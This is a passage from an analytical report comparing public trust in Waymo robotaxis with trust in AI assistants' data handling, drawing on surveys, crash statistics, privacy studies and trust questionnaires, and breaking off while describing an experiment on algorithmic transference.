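The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer also points out in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier versions drove some of the 271 million miles. He thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. If that means ten times safer, Waymo falls short on injury crashes, where its rate is between five and six times lower than people's, but meets the standard on serious ones, where its rate is about 19 times lower.

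In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the number of people human drivers kill.

### Mistaken beliefs and reasonable refusals

Only 7% of Americans in YouGov's May 2026 survey thought a driverless car was safer than one with an average driver, which is the clearest sign that people underrate robotaxis. The evidence supports this minority's view for Waymo's cars on city streets.

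Living near the cars may help a little, but it doesn't seem to correct the belief. In a June 2026 poll of Texans reported by Fox 4, 36% of respondents in Austin considered driverless cars safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Austin has had Waymo's service for longer, but it is also a technology hub.

The University of Southern California's survey of Los Angeles County asked about several kinds of transport and two kinds of danger. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* reports the share who rated each as safe or very safe:

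| Transport | Safe from accidents | Safe from harassment or crime |
|---|---|---|
| Metro | 23% | 6% |
| Bus | 19% | 12% |
| Uber or Lyft with a driver | 12% | 17% |
| Driverless cars such as Waymo | 9% | 23% |

Survey respondents in Los Angeles County rated driverless cars lowest for safety from accidents, although Waymo's injury rate there is 65% below the human benchmark. But the three-point gap with Uber and Lyft could be due to chance, and even private cars got only 27%, so respondents may think that traffic in general is dangerous. USC Schaeffer notes that they may distrust the drivers around a Waymo more than the Waymo itself. That wouldn't justify the low rating, since Waymo's figures include crashes that other drivers cause.

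Survey answers about personal safety suggest that people consider what removing the driver changes. Only 13% of women felt safe from harassment or crime in a car with a driver, while 21% felt safe in a driverless one. For men, the figures were 23% and 25%. A woman who prefers a robotaxi late at night for this reason may still think it more likely to crash, so a single trust score would hide both judgements.

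People can decline to ride in a robotaxi without misjudging its safety. On a five-mile trip across town, the chance of being in a crash that injures someone is about 1 in 53,000 at the human benchmark rate and about 1 in 300,000 at Waymo's rate. The robotaxi therefore avoids about 16 such crashes per million trips. If a passenger would pay $50,000 to avoid one, the extra safety on this trip is worth about 78 cents to her. She can know Waymo's record and still choose an ordinary taxi because it costs a dollar less, comes sooner, or gives a neighbour work.

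Calibration concerns only what a person believes about the car's performance. The nurse who rated her trust in robotaxis at three out of ten looks badly calibrated if she was thinking of crashes on San Francisco's streets, but three may be about right if she was thinking of freeway construction zones.

### Why riders are more comfortable

Bishop reports that in Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of people who hadn't. This doesn't show that riding made people more comfortable, because each person was surveyed only once and people who are already comfortable are more likely to take a ride.

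Self-selection could explain the whole gap in comfort between people who have ridden in an automated car and people who haven't. Going by Pew's figures, about 50 of every 1,000 adults have ridden in one, and 20 of them are very comfortable. About 930 haven't, and about 47 of them are very comfortable. So 20 of the 67 very comfortable people (30%) have ridden in one, compared with about 3% of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, very comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as others to have tried it.

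A ninefold difference is large but plausible. Most people don't pay to ride in a car that frightens them. Riders also need to live in or visit a city with robotaxis, and in Los Angeles they were more often under 40 and university-educated. Still, a ride probably reassures some people, and Pew's figures don't rule out a large effect.

A before-and-after ride study would ask people how comfortable they are, take them for a ride and ask again. This removes the differences between riders and non-riders, but volunteers are already willing to get in, and people tend to be polite about a free ride. It would be better to offer free rides to a random half of a large group and compare everyone in that half, including those who turned the ride down, with everyone in the other half. Researchers should ask again months later, because comfort might rise or fall as the novelty of an empty driver's seat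 wears off.

The month-long attention studies come close to this for partial automation, since the researchers gave participants the cars and watched their behaviour change. Familiarity made drivers rely on the system more, without giving them good evidence that it was reliable. A robotaxi passenger learns even less from one smooth trip. If rides do raise trust in Waymo, they bring that trust closer to what the cars' performance justifies, but a smooth ride with a company whose cars perform worse would reassure people just as much.

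### Knowing more without trusting more

More Americans now understand what driverless cars are, but their confidence in them has barely changed. In a JD Power survey of 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026, 58% correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. JD Power's confidence index, which combines comfort with driverless vehicles and intention to buy one, was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026.

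If learning the definition had made people much more confident, the index should have risen. If it had added 20 points to a person's score, the extra 15% of owners who knew the definition in 2026 would have raised the average by 3 points. Either the effect was smaller or something else, such as bad news about robotaxis, cancelled it out.

This isn't very surprising, because the definition of full automation contains no information about safety. Someone who thought a "self-driving" car came with a supervising driver might well trust it less after learning that it didn't. Reimer told Sataua that people accept technology more readily when they understand its limitations, but J.D. Power's question about definitions doesn't test that. A better test would be to show some people Waymo's crash rates and others its failures in construction zones, then check whether each group's beliefs moved in the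 right direction.

Owners' trust also depended on what the car would carry. JD Power found that 54% had high trust in a driverless vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children. The car is equally likely to crash on either errand. Owners seem to have considered how bad a crash would be as well as how likely, so their answers are a poor measure of how well they think the car drives.

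In the AAA Foundation's surveys, trust in partial automation rose over the years while trust in driverless cars fell, even though the evidence on crashes favoured driverless cars. The studies that found no safety benefit from partial automation covered older BMWs and Nissans, and newer systems may be better. Even so, it is hard to attribute these opposite trends to people learning from crash statistics.

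### How long a crash affects trust

AAA's yearly surveys show fear rising after the fatal crashes of March 2018 and not after the Cruise accident of October 2023. One possible explanation is that reactions to a crash fade quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a notorious crash makes an extra 15% of people afraid and that this effect halves every two months:

| Time since the crash | Extra people afraid |
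|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 12% |
| 3 months | 5% |
| 12 months | less than 1% |

AAA surveyed people about three weeks after the 2018 pedestrian death but about three months after the Cruise accident. A survey of about 1,000 people would easily detect a 12-point increase but could miss a 5-point one. Because AAA's survey is yearly, its results can't show whether people reacted strongly to both accidents and the reaction faded, or whether they cared about the first and ignored the second.

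InsideEVs reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had emerged from behind a parked SUV during school drop-off. Yet opinion of driverless cars in YouGov's surveys improved slightly between September 2025 and May 2026. If the accident hurt national opinion, the effect was small, had faded by May, or was outweighed by something else.

Local opinion may have been different. Santa Monica is in Los Angeles County, where the university's survey began on 20 February, weeks after the accident. Some of the people who rated Waymo the least safe form of transport may have been thinking of that child. There is no matching result from before the accident, so the survey can't show whether the rating had fallen.

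To measure how long a crash affects trust, researchers would need to survey the same people before the crash, soon after it and again months later, and ask whether they had heard about it. Because crashes are unpredictable, this requires a panel that already answers questions every month. Pollsters have shown people Tesla's crash record and then asked about their confidence, but this method measures only the effect in the first few minutes.

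A sharp loss of trust after one incident can be reasonable. If a human driver enters a construction zone by mistake, we learn something about that driver, but when three Waymos enter the same closure, the likely cause is a weakness that every car in the fleet shares. Trust ought to fall quickly in that case and recover once the company has fixed the fault and shown that the fix works.

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 over construction zones. In June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen incursions, and in late July it began bringing the rides back. Anyone who took their return as proof that the cars could now handle construction zones was trusting the cars too soon.

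## What people believe about AI assistants' data practices, and what they do

About half of American adults use an AI assistant, while few have ridden in a robotaxi. Yet anyone can look up how often Waymo's cars crash, and there is no public count of how often AI companies misuse users' conversations.

Many chatbot users expect AI to make their personal information less secure. In Pew's February 2026 survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 71% of adults expected this from the growing use of AI, and only 3% expected their information to become more secure. Since 49% of adults used chatbots, at least 20% must both use them and expect their information to become less secure. That is about two in five chatbot users. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 35% of adults.

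The security question covered AI of every kind, so some people may have been thinking of scammers or face recognition and not of what ChatGPT keeps. Pew came closer to assistants when it asked people who don't use chatbots how much each of five reasons mattered:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
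| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 11% |

People worried more about their personal information than about wrong answers, which are an assistant's nearest equivalent to a malfunction. When the AAA Foundation asked drivers about each worry separately, it found that they were much more worried about malfunctions than data privacy. The difference makes sense, since a fault in a driverless car can kill someone and a wrong answer about a recipe is unlikely to do serious harm.

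Privacy may still keep fewer people away than the table suggests. Because 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, at most 40% can be interested but put off mainly by privacy. Fear of AI also doesn't always go with avoiding it. Adults under 30 are more likely than those aged 65 and over both to use chatbots (66% versus 23%) and to expect AI to be bad for society (48% versus 35%).

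British users seem fairly relaxed about some uses of their conversations and alarmed by others. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an assistant at least once a month. (One of the researchers works at Google, which makes one.) Participants rated their concern about ten scenarios, including these:

| What happens to a user's conversations | Quite or very concerned |
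|---|---|
| The company trains and improves its AI models on them | 9% |
| The company's staff read them | 25% |
| The authorities use them as evidence | 29% |
| Advertisers buy insights about the user's health | 52% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions about the user's finances | 59% |
| A cyberattack leaks them | 63% |

Like the drivers whom Perry and Ammari interviewed, these users cared more about where their data ended up than about a company having it. The wording probably contributed to this result, because "train and improve" sounds harmless, while the scenario about credit agencies explicitly included damage to the user's credit score.

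### What people tell AI assistants

People often misremember what they have typed, so their conversations are better evidence of what they disclose than surveys are. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They had a language model label 1.24 million messages, and 34.5% contained personal information. The typical user had disclosed some personal information by 14% of the way through their history.

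Much of this information was mundane. A quarter of the messages with personal information were about work or education, and few people would mind a stranger knowing they have an exam on Friday. But 11.6% were about the user's mood, personality or state of mind, and 1.9%, or about 8,000 messages, contained account credentials.

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate. Personal data appeared in 35% of the conversations of 300 regular users in the United States and four European countries. The study period began in December 2022, and the share of participants who disclosed any personal data rose from between 60% and 70% early in the period to more than 90% later. Karnam and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of deepening trust.

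Heavier use alone could produce much the same rise. If each conversation has a 35% chance of containing personal data, regardless of how much the user trusts OpenAI, someone who has three conversations in a month has a 73% chance of disclosing something (1 − 0.65³). Someone who has six has a 92% chance.

How much people disclose also depends heavily on the task. More than half of the conversations about mental health contained personal data, as did more than half of those about job searches and drafting emails. An assistant can't write a CV for someone who won't say where they have worked, so disclosing what a task requires is only weak evidence that people trust the company.

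Estimates of how often people share health information vary widely with what researchers count. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations contained personal health information. In Zaman and Garimella's data, about 2% of messages disclosed something about physical or mental health. The higher figure counts conversations, so one remark about a bad back is enough to include a whole conversation. It also seems to include details such as age, when people gave them for a fitness question.

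People who give researchers their whole chat history, as Karnam and colleagues' participants did for $5, probably guard their privacy less than most. Surveys that avoid this problem have a worse one, because they rely on respondents to recognise which information is sensitive. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used an assistant at least weekly. Of those who used one in their leisure time, 37% said they never used it with sensitive information, and another 13% said they always edited such information out. Grosse and Ebert warn that someone who asks what to do about their depression may not realise that they have shared something sensitive.

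However, ignorance can't fully explain what people share with chatbots. In Tran and colleagues' study, 82% of American ChatGPT users called chat data sensitive or highly sensitive, and many had still discussed their health, money or legal problems with it. The same users were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month.

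These answers are compatible because someone who types a question about a rash chooses what to reveal and gets an answer straight away, whereas giving an assistant access to an inbox reveals everything in it, including other people's messages. Even so, in Grosse and Ebert's survey, 16% of leisure users and 24% of people who used an assistant at work had connected it to another program, such as a calendar or email.

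### Who changes the settings, and who leaves

Only 15 of the 211 users in Malki and colleagues' study, or 7%, had opted out of letting a company train its models on their conversations. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. More users had deleted their chat history (31%) or removed sensitive details from what they typed (27%).

Only 61 of the 211 knew that they could opt out of training, so about three quarters of those who left it switched on did so without knowing they had a choice. Digital resignation can't explain why they left it on, because they didn't know about the setting. Of the 61 who did know, at least 46 hadn't used it. Some of them were perhaps resigned, but others may not have minded, given how few people were concerned about training.

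These are self-reports, and the companies have the data on what people actually do. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, switched from training on consumers' chats only if they opted in to training on them unless they opted out, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up and required them to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic must know how many refused, but even that number would need careful interpretation, because people in a hurry click whatever closes a pop-up.

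There is hardly any direct evidence on whether people leave an AI assistant after a privacy incident, but overall usage figures show no mass departure. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who used ChatGPT rose from 34% in early 2025 to 44% a year later. During that year, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumers' chats, including ones they had deleted. OpenAI says the order ended on 26 September 2025.

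However, total use could have risen even if some people quit ChatGPT over the court order. If 3% of adults had quit for that reason while 13% started using it for the first time, use would still have risen by ten points. Pew also changed the wording of its question between the two surveys, and many users may never have heard of the order.

A few people do choose an assistant for its privacy terms. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support. Several had picked Claude over ChatGPT because Anthropic stated at the time that it would not link data from different sessions. They couldn't check whether this was true, just as GM's customers couldn't check whether GM followed its privacy policy, and a company can change its terms. Some users of DeepSeek's models rely less on the developer's word by running the models on servers outside China.

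Others keep using AI assistants although they worry about their data. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes people who turned to chatbots for their mental health because they felt they had nowhere else to go. Someone in that position is unlikely to compare privacy policies, and we can't infer from their use of ChatGPT that they approve of how OpenAI handles data.

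### What the companies' terms allow

All six US developers examined in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), including Google and Meta, trained their models on users' chats by default. Most let people opt out, but some did not. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents. Stanford (2025) reports that Jennifer King, the study's lead author, answered "Absolutely yes" when asked whether users should worry about their privacy.

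The terms for ChatGPT and Claude are now broadly similar. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, on the retention rules that Anthropic publishes, and on a summary of OpenAI's privacy policy by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms:

| | ChatGPT (consumer accounts) | Claude (consumer accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user switches it off |
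| Exceptions after opting out | A conversation on which the user gives feedback | Anthropic may still process some content |
| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days, except for legal or security reasons | Gone from storage within 30 days |
| De-identified copies for training | Deletion doesn't reach them | Kept for up to five years if the user allows training |

Opting out of training on ChatGPT has exceptions that are easy to miss. OpenAI explains that if a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up, the entire conversation may be used for training. Opting out also covers only new conversations, so someone who finds the setting after two years of chatting can't use it to protect those earlier conversations.

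OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but it can train on chats from personal accounts unless the user changes a setting. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, people were more careful at work, where 22% always removed sensitive details, compared with 13% in their leisure time. They may have been protecting clients or their jobs. Some may also have been using personal accounts at work, which would justify the extra care.

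Malki and colleagues point out that developers' staff can access chats, which is a separate issue from whether the chats are used for training. Only 40% of their participants had heard of staff access before the survey, but 91% thought it possible once they read about it.

### What users think happens to their conversations

In Grosse and Ebert's mid-2024 survey, 54% of weekly users did not know that companies could use their chats to improve a model, while 36% did. When asked about opting out, 77% weren't sure whether they could. In a later survey by Malki and colleagues, 76% said they had already heard of training on chats. Awareness may have grown between the surveys, but Malki and colleagues also explained model training at the start of theirs, which may have led some people to think they already knew about it.

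People who know about training don't necessarily understand the controls. When Malki and colleagues asked what opting out would do, 54% correctly said it would stop future training but leave in place what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought it would do nothing.

People were generally right about how deletion affects their account, but often overestimated its effect on the model. 88% expected a deleted chat history to be permanently gone within days, which is not far from the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves. But 53% also expected the model to eventually lose what it had learned from those chats. A company could guarantee that only by retraining the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Malki and colleagues found no widespread industrial use of methods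 that make a model forget selected data.

Other users overestimate how exposed their data is. Assistants with a memory feature can store details from earlier conversations and look them up when they seem relevant, which is separate from training the model. Some of the people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that this feature added their conversations to the model's general knowledge, where other users might come across them. Correcting that mistake would make the memory feature look safer, but correcting the one about deletion would make the company's promises look weaker, so better information would raise some users' trust and lower others'.

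People can misunderstand even a plainly labelled privacy control. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), some participants thought "local-only processing" determined whether their chats would appear on their other devices, when it determines whether the company's servers handle the conversation at all. Among those who understood what happens when a company trains on their data, many described this as close to betrayal.

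The most consequential misunderstanding may be about confidentiality. *Engagement-Optimized Care* reports that people told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversation felt private. AI companies do not have the legal duty of confidentiality that therapists in the United States have, and a court can demand the chats.

The term "de-identified" can also make data sound safer than it is. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or gender, then had a language model guess those facts from the remaining messages. It correctly placed 95% of Indian users but only 53% of Pakistanis, and recognised 89% of men but only 50% of women, partly because it took technical questions as a sign of a man. It identified nobody aged 45 or over. Guessing someone's country reveals much less than naming them, and Anthropic may remove more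 than Zaman and Garimella did. But deleting your name from a prompt hides less than you might expect, and an advertiser could act on a guess even if it is wrong.

### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally more receptive to AI. A comparison of 27 countries pointed the same way. Yet all 36 insurance executives the researchers surveyed would have aimed AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

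Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who has no idea how a program could judge whether a joke is funny may feel awe when it does, and awe makes people want to use it. People who know about pattern-matching are less impressed. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were instead more receptive to it.

People who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, even though they saw it as less capable and less ethical than others did and feared it more. This is a good reason not to treat use as a sign of trust. A person can marvel at an assistant and use it every day while suspecting that it is unethical.

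Pew found that 29% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI expected it to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. This seems to differ from the earlier findings, but Pew asked how much people had heard about AI instead of testing their knowledge, and asked about its future effects instead of whether they wanted to use it now.

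Tully and colleagues tested general knowledge of AI, not knowledge of where conversations go, so their results don't show that the people who know least about data handling disclose the most. In Malki and colleagues' sample, people educated beyond a bachelor's degree had nearly eight times the odds of having opted out of training as people with only a bachelor's. The whole sample included just 15 opt-outs, though, so a few different answers could have changed that figure a great deal.

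### Why using an assistant teaches little about its data handling

Experience is a poor guide to whether a company deserves people's trust with their data. In an invented example, an assistant is either good and never makes an error, or bad and makes one in 5% of uses. A new user thinks the two equally likely, then uses it 100 times and notices nothing wrong.

If she notices a share *q* of all errors, a bad assistant has a chance of (1 − 0.05*q*)¹⁰⁰ of getting through 100 uses without her noticing anything. Call this chance *c*. A good assistant always gets through, so the probability that hers is bad is now *c* ÷ (1 + *c*):

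| Share of errors she notices | Chance that the assistant is bad after 100 clean uses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 1% | 49% |

The top row roughly describes how someone learns whether an assistant gives correct train times, because a traveller on an empty platform notices the mistake. The bottom row is closer to data handling. If the company passes a user's question about a lump to an advertiser, she will probably never find out. After 100 uses she knows almost nothing more than when she started, and she would need about 10,000 uses with no sign of a problem to be as sure as the traveller. At one use a day, that would take 28 years.

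Real misuse is even harder to learn about, because a company's decision to sell data applies to all its customers rather than to a random 5% of uses. GM's customers could have driven through four years of data sales without learning about them from their trips. A company can also behave well for years and then change its policy, so a long clean record is less informative about next year.

Users can also see misuse where there was none. Someone who tells an assistant about a sore knee and then gets an advertisement for knee supports may conclude that the company sold the conversation. It may have, or the advertisement may have come from a search for knee exercises the day before. Experience can therefore make people too suspicious as well as too trusting, and they can hardly tell from experience alone which mistake they are making.

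A robotaxi passenger can at least look up the company's safety record. An assistant's user needs some equivalent.

### Audits, breach notices and a copy of one's own data

A user can learn as much from one outside audit as from thousands of ordinary uses. In the same invented example, if an audit catches a bad assistant 80% of the time and always passes a good one, a single pass cuts the chance that the assistant is bad from 50% to 17% (0.2 ÷ 1.2). The user who notices 1% of errors would have to use the assistant about 3,200 times without noticing an error to learn as much.

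Such audits can check some data handling. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what the sites sent out. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and fifteen shared the conversation's web address or identifier with advertising, analytics or social-media services. Three sent readable snippets of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a site's owner replay what visitors did. No user would notice any of this from the chat window. The tests of connected-car apps found much the same.

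Recording web traffic can show that data went to another company, but not what happened to it next. It can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic deletes a chat after 30 days, or who on the staff reads it in the meantime. Auditors would need access to the companies' systems to check that, and users would have to trust the auditors.

A company can notify people of a data breach they could not have seen, but only after it has found the breach. A company that searches hard for intrusions may send more notices than one that never looks, so counting notices can make the careful company look worse. Breach notices also cover only data that someone took, and not the uses of data that a company's terms permit, which users misunderstand most often.

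People can also ask for their own data. Karnam and colleagues' participants used the right of access under European data-protection law to get their ChatGPT histories, and 47% of Malki and colleagues' users knew that they could export theirs. An export reminds people how much they have typed, but it doesn't necessarily show which employees read it or what a model learned from it. Still, a single request can sometimes uncover what ordinary use does not, as when one person's request for their file set off the California case against GM.

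It is less clear whether such evidence changes how much people trust an assistant. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a trial of a privacy panel inside the chat. Seven participants said the panel made them think more about privacy and be more careful about what they submitted. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots".

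People said this after a study about privacy, and nobody knows how many were still removing names from their prompts a month later. The panel also made participants think about what they typed, not what the company does with it, so someone can stop pasting clients' emails into ChatGPT without changing how much they trust OpenAI.

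## Tests of whether attitudes carry over from one AI system to another

In February 2026, Pew asked the same sample of Americans about driverless cars and about AI and personal data. It found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and 71% expected AI to make people's personal information less secure. Pew published the two sets of results separately, so the share who gave both answers could be from 42% to 71%, and the figures don't show whether people who gave one answer were more likely to give the other.

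A correlation between the answers would show this. It is 0 when knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the other, and 1 when it predicts the other perfectly. If both attitudes follow a bell curve, a correlation can be turned into a more familiar number:

| Correlation between wariness of cars and of assistants | Chance that someone warier than average of cars is also warier than average of assistants |
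|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Even with a correlation of 0.6, which is high for answers about two different products, guessing a person's attitude to one product from their attitude to the other would be wrong for three people in ten.

### The same people, asked about several kinds of AI

Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Each person rated their support for four uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 4:

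| Use of AI | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Autonomous surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| Automated cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |

In 2020, people's average answers about driverless vehicles and autonomous surgery were almost the same. The averages would match if each person felt the same about both, but also if half the country liked only the cars and the other half liked only the surgery. The article gives averages and a separate statistical model for each use, but not the correlation between people's answers about the two. The researchers planned to publish the data, which would let anyone calculate that correlation.

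The models show some signs of a general attitude toward AI. Horowitz and colleagues scored people's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on whether they used it at home or work, whether they thought of film and music recommendations as algorithms, and two knowledge questions. People with higher scores were more supportive of every use of AI except weapons. Using AI accounted for most of this link, and the knowledge questions made no clear difference.

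But the link is weak. Each extra point of familiarity was associated with only about 0.09 points more support for driverless vehicles, and three people in the 2020 survey scored 5. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.12 between familiarity and support for the vehicles. If the correlation for surgery is similar, familiarity alone would produce a correlation of 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.01, between support for vehicles and support for surgery. Any strong correlation between the two must come from something else that influences people's answers to both questions.

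Other results fit better with the idea that people judge each AI system separately. Republicans were less supportive of driverless vehicles than Democrats but more supportive of autonomous weapons, and the parties didn't differ clearly on surgery. A general dislike of AI in one party can't explain both differences. People in the main car-making states were less supportive of driverless vehicles, and people in states with many healthcare jobs were more supportive of autonomous surgery. Both groups may have been thinking about their local industries more than about AI.

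Having used ride-hailing predicted support for driverless vehicles much better than familiarity with AI did. Of the 564 people who had never used ride-hailing before the pandemic, 42% supported driverless vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had. The difference remained large after Horowitz and colleagues controlled for age, education and other characteristics. They suggest that people who already let someone else drive find it easier to let a machine do it. By the same reasoning, the best predictor of whether people trust an AI assistant with personal data might be whether they trust their email provider with it, even though email needn't involve AI.

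British surveys have covered more uses. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of about 4,000 adults on 17 uses of AI. In it, 72% were concerned about driverless cars, and 88% saw benefits in using AI to assess the risk of cancer. These figures can't be compared directly, because a person can see benefits in a technology and still be concerned about it. A second survey, published in 2025, added large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The headline results of both surveys again give the percentage of people who held a view about each use. They show that Britons as a group distinguish between uses of AI, but not whether the people most worried about cars are also the most worried about chatbots.

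### One questionnaire for a car and a chatbot

Researchers can compare trust in a car with trust in an assistant more easily if they measure both in the same way. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the AI", from 1 to 7.

They showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. In one of the two videos the AI worked well, and in the other it failed. The failing car approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. People filled in the questionnaire after each video and also rated the risk from 0 to 100:

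| Video | Trust | Distrust | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers correctly | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Chatbot that answers wrongly | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Car that drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Car that seems not to stop | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

Whether the AI worked explained 45% of the variation in trust, while whether it was a car or a chatbot explained less than 1%. People trusted the failing car and the failing chatbot about equally little, though they thought the car was almost twice as risky. These results may not mean that attitudes to cars predict attitudes to assistants, because the videos gave earlier attitudes little chance to affect trust. Hardly anyone would trust a chatbot that gets the colour of the sky wrong, whatever they thought of AI before, and most people who worry about how an assistant handles data have not seen such clear evidence of failure.

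A questionnaire can measure people's attitudes to two products well even if those attitudes are unrelated. Similarly, a kitchen scale can weigh both flour and apples, but that doesn't mean people who buy more flour also buy more apples.

Scharowski and colleagues also tested the questionnaire's structure on all the answers combined. This doesn't establish that each statement works the same way for a car as for a chatbot. People may call a car dependable because it always brakes, but a chatbot dependable because it doesn't invent facts. If they understand the statements differently, a 4 for a car and a 4 for a chatbot may not be the same amount of trust. The researchers found no substantial differences in how the individual statements performed across the four videos, which is reassuring but isn't a full test.

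Everyone rated both a car and a chatbot, so the study could have measured the missing correlation, but the article doesn't report it. Each person saw videos of either the good car and the bad chatbot or the bad car and the good chatbot. From the published averages, I estimate that this pairing alone would create a correlation of about −0.45 across the whole sample, even if people's attitudes to cars and chatbots were unrelated. The correlation would be meaningful only among people who saw the same pair of videos.

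Chance decided which video people saw first, which allows an even more useful test. About 370 people rated the good chatbot before seeing any car, and about the same number rated it just after watching a car fail to slow down for a pedestrian. If the second group trusted the chatbot less, the car's failure must have affected their trust in it. A comparison between groups of that size would usually detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The article doesn't report this comparison either. The result could also go the other way, since a chatbot that knows its facts may look better in contrast to a car that has just failed.

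The questionnaire was designed to measure trust and distrust as two ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues found that two separate scores, with a correlation of −0.70, fitted the answers better, though they acknowledge that the mix of positive and negative statements may partly explain this. If the distinction is real, it applies well to assistants. In their example, a person can trust a chatbot to write a poem but distrust its scientific references. A person could also trust its answers but distrust what the company does with the questions. Averaging the two scores would put that person in the middle of the scale, next to someone with no opinion.

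Researchers have also used the same acceptance model for cars and assistants. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, fitted a version of the Technology Acceptance Model to answers from 312 American students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They then repeated the analysis with 640 adults and "smart technologies" in general. These are the total effects on people's intention to use the product:

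| Influence on intention | Voice assistants, students | Smart technologies, adults |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness | 0.46 | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Trust | 0.32 | 0.36 to 0.42 |

Trust matters here, as it does in most models of automated cars. The two figures for adults are for two kinds of trust. Trust in how well the technology works had a total effect of 0.42, and trust in its good intentions and integrity, which Choung and colleagues connect with protecting privacy, had an effect of 0.36. This gap is much smaller than the one between performance and data misuse in the Tehran study of shared driverless cars. The comparison is rough, because believing a product has good intentions isn't the opposite of fearing that someone will misuse your data.

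The model's good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. Its five variables form ten pairs, and it includes a path between the variables in nine of those pairs. A model with that many paths can reproduce almost any set of correlations, so the fit tests only whether the model is right to leave out a direct path from trust to intention.

Even if a demanding model fitted both products, that would be little evidence that attitudes carry over from one to the other. Suppose everyone who trusts cars wants to use cars, and everyone who trusts assistants wants to use assistants. The same model would fit both perfectly, even if nobody trusted both. Choung and colleagues didn't ask about self-driving cars, which they leave to future research.

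### When one system's failure counts against another

Experiments can test carry-over directly by telling people about one system's failure and then asking about another system. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung did this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people in total. In one experiment, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had cut her hours, and half read that a person had. The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky.

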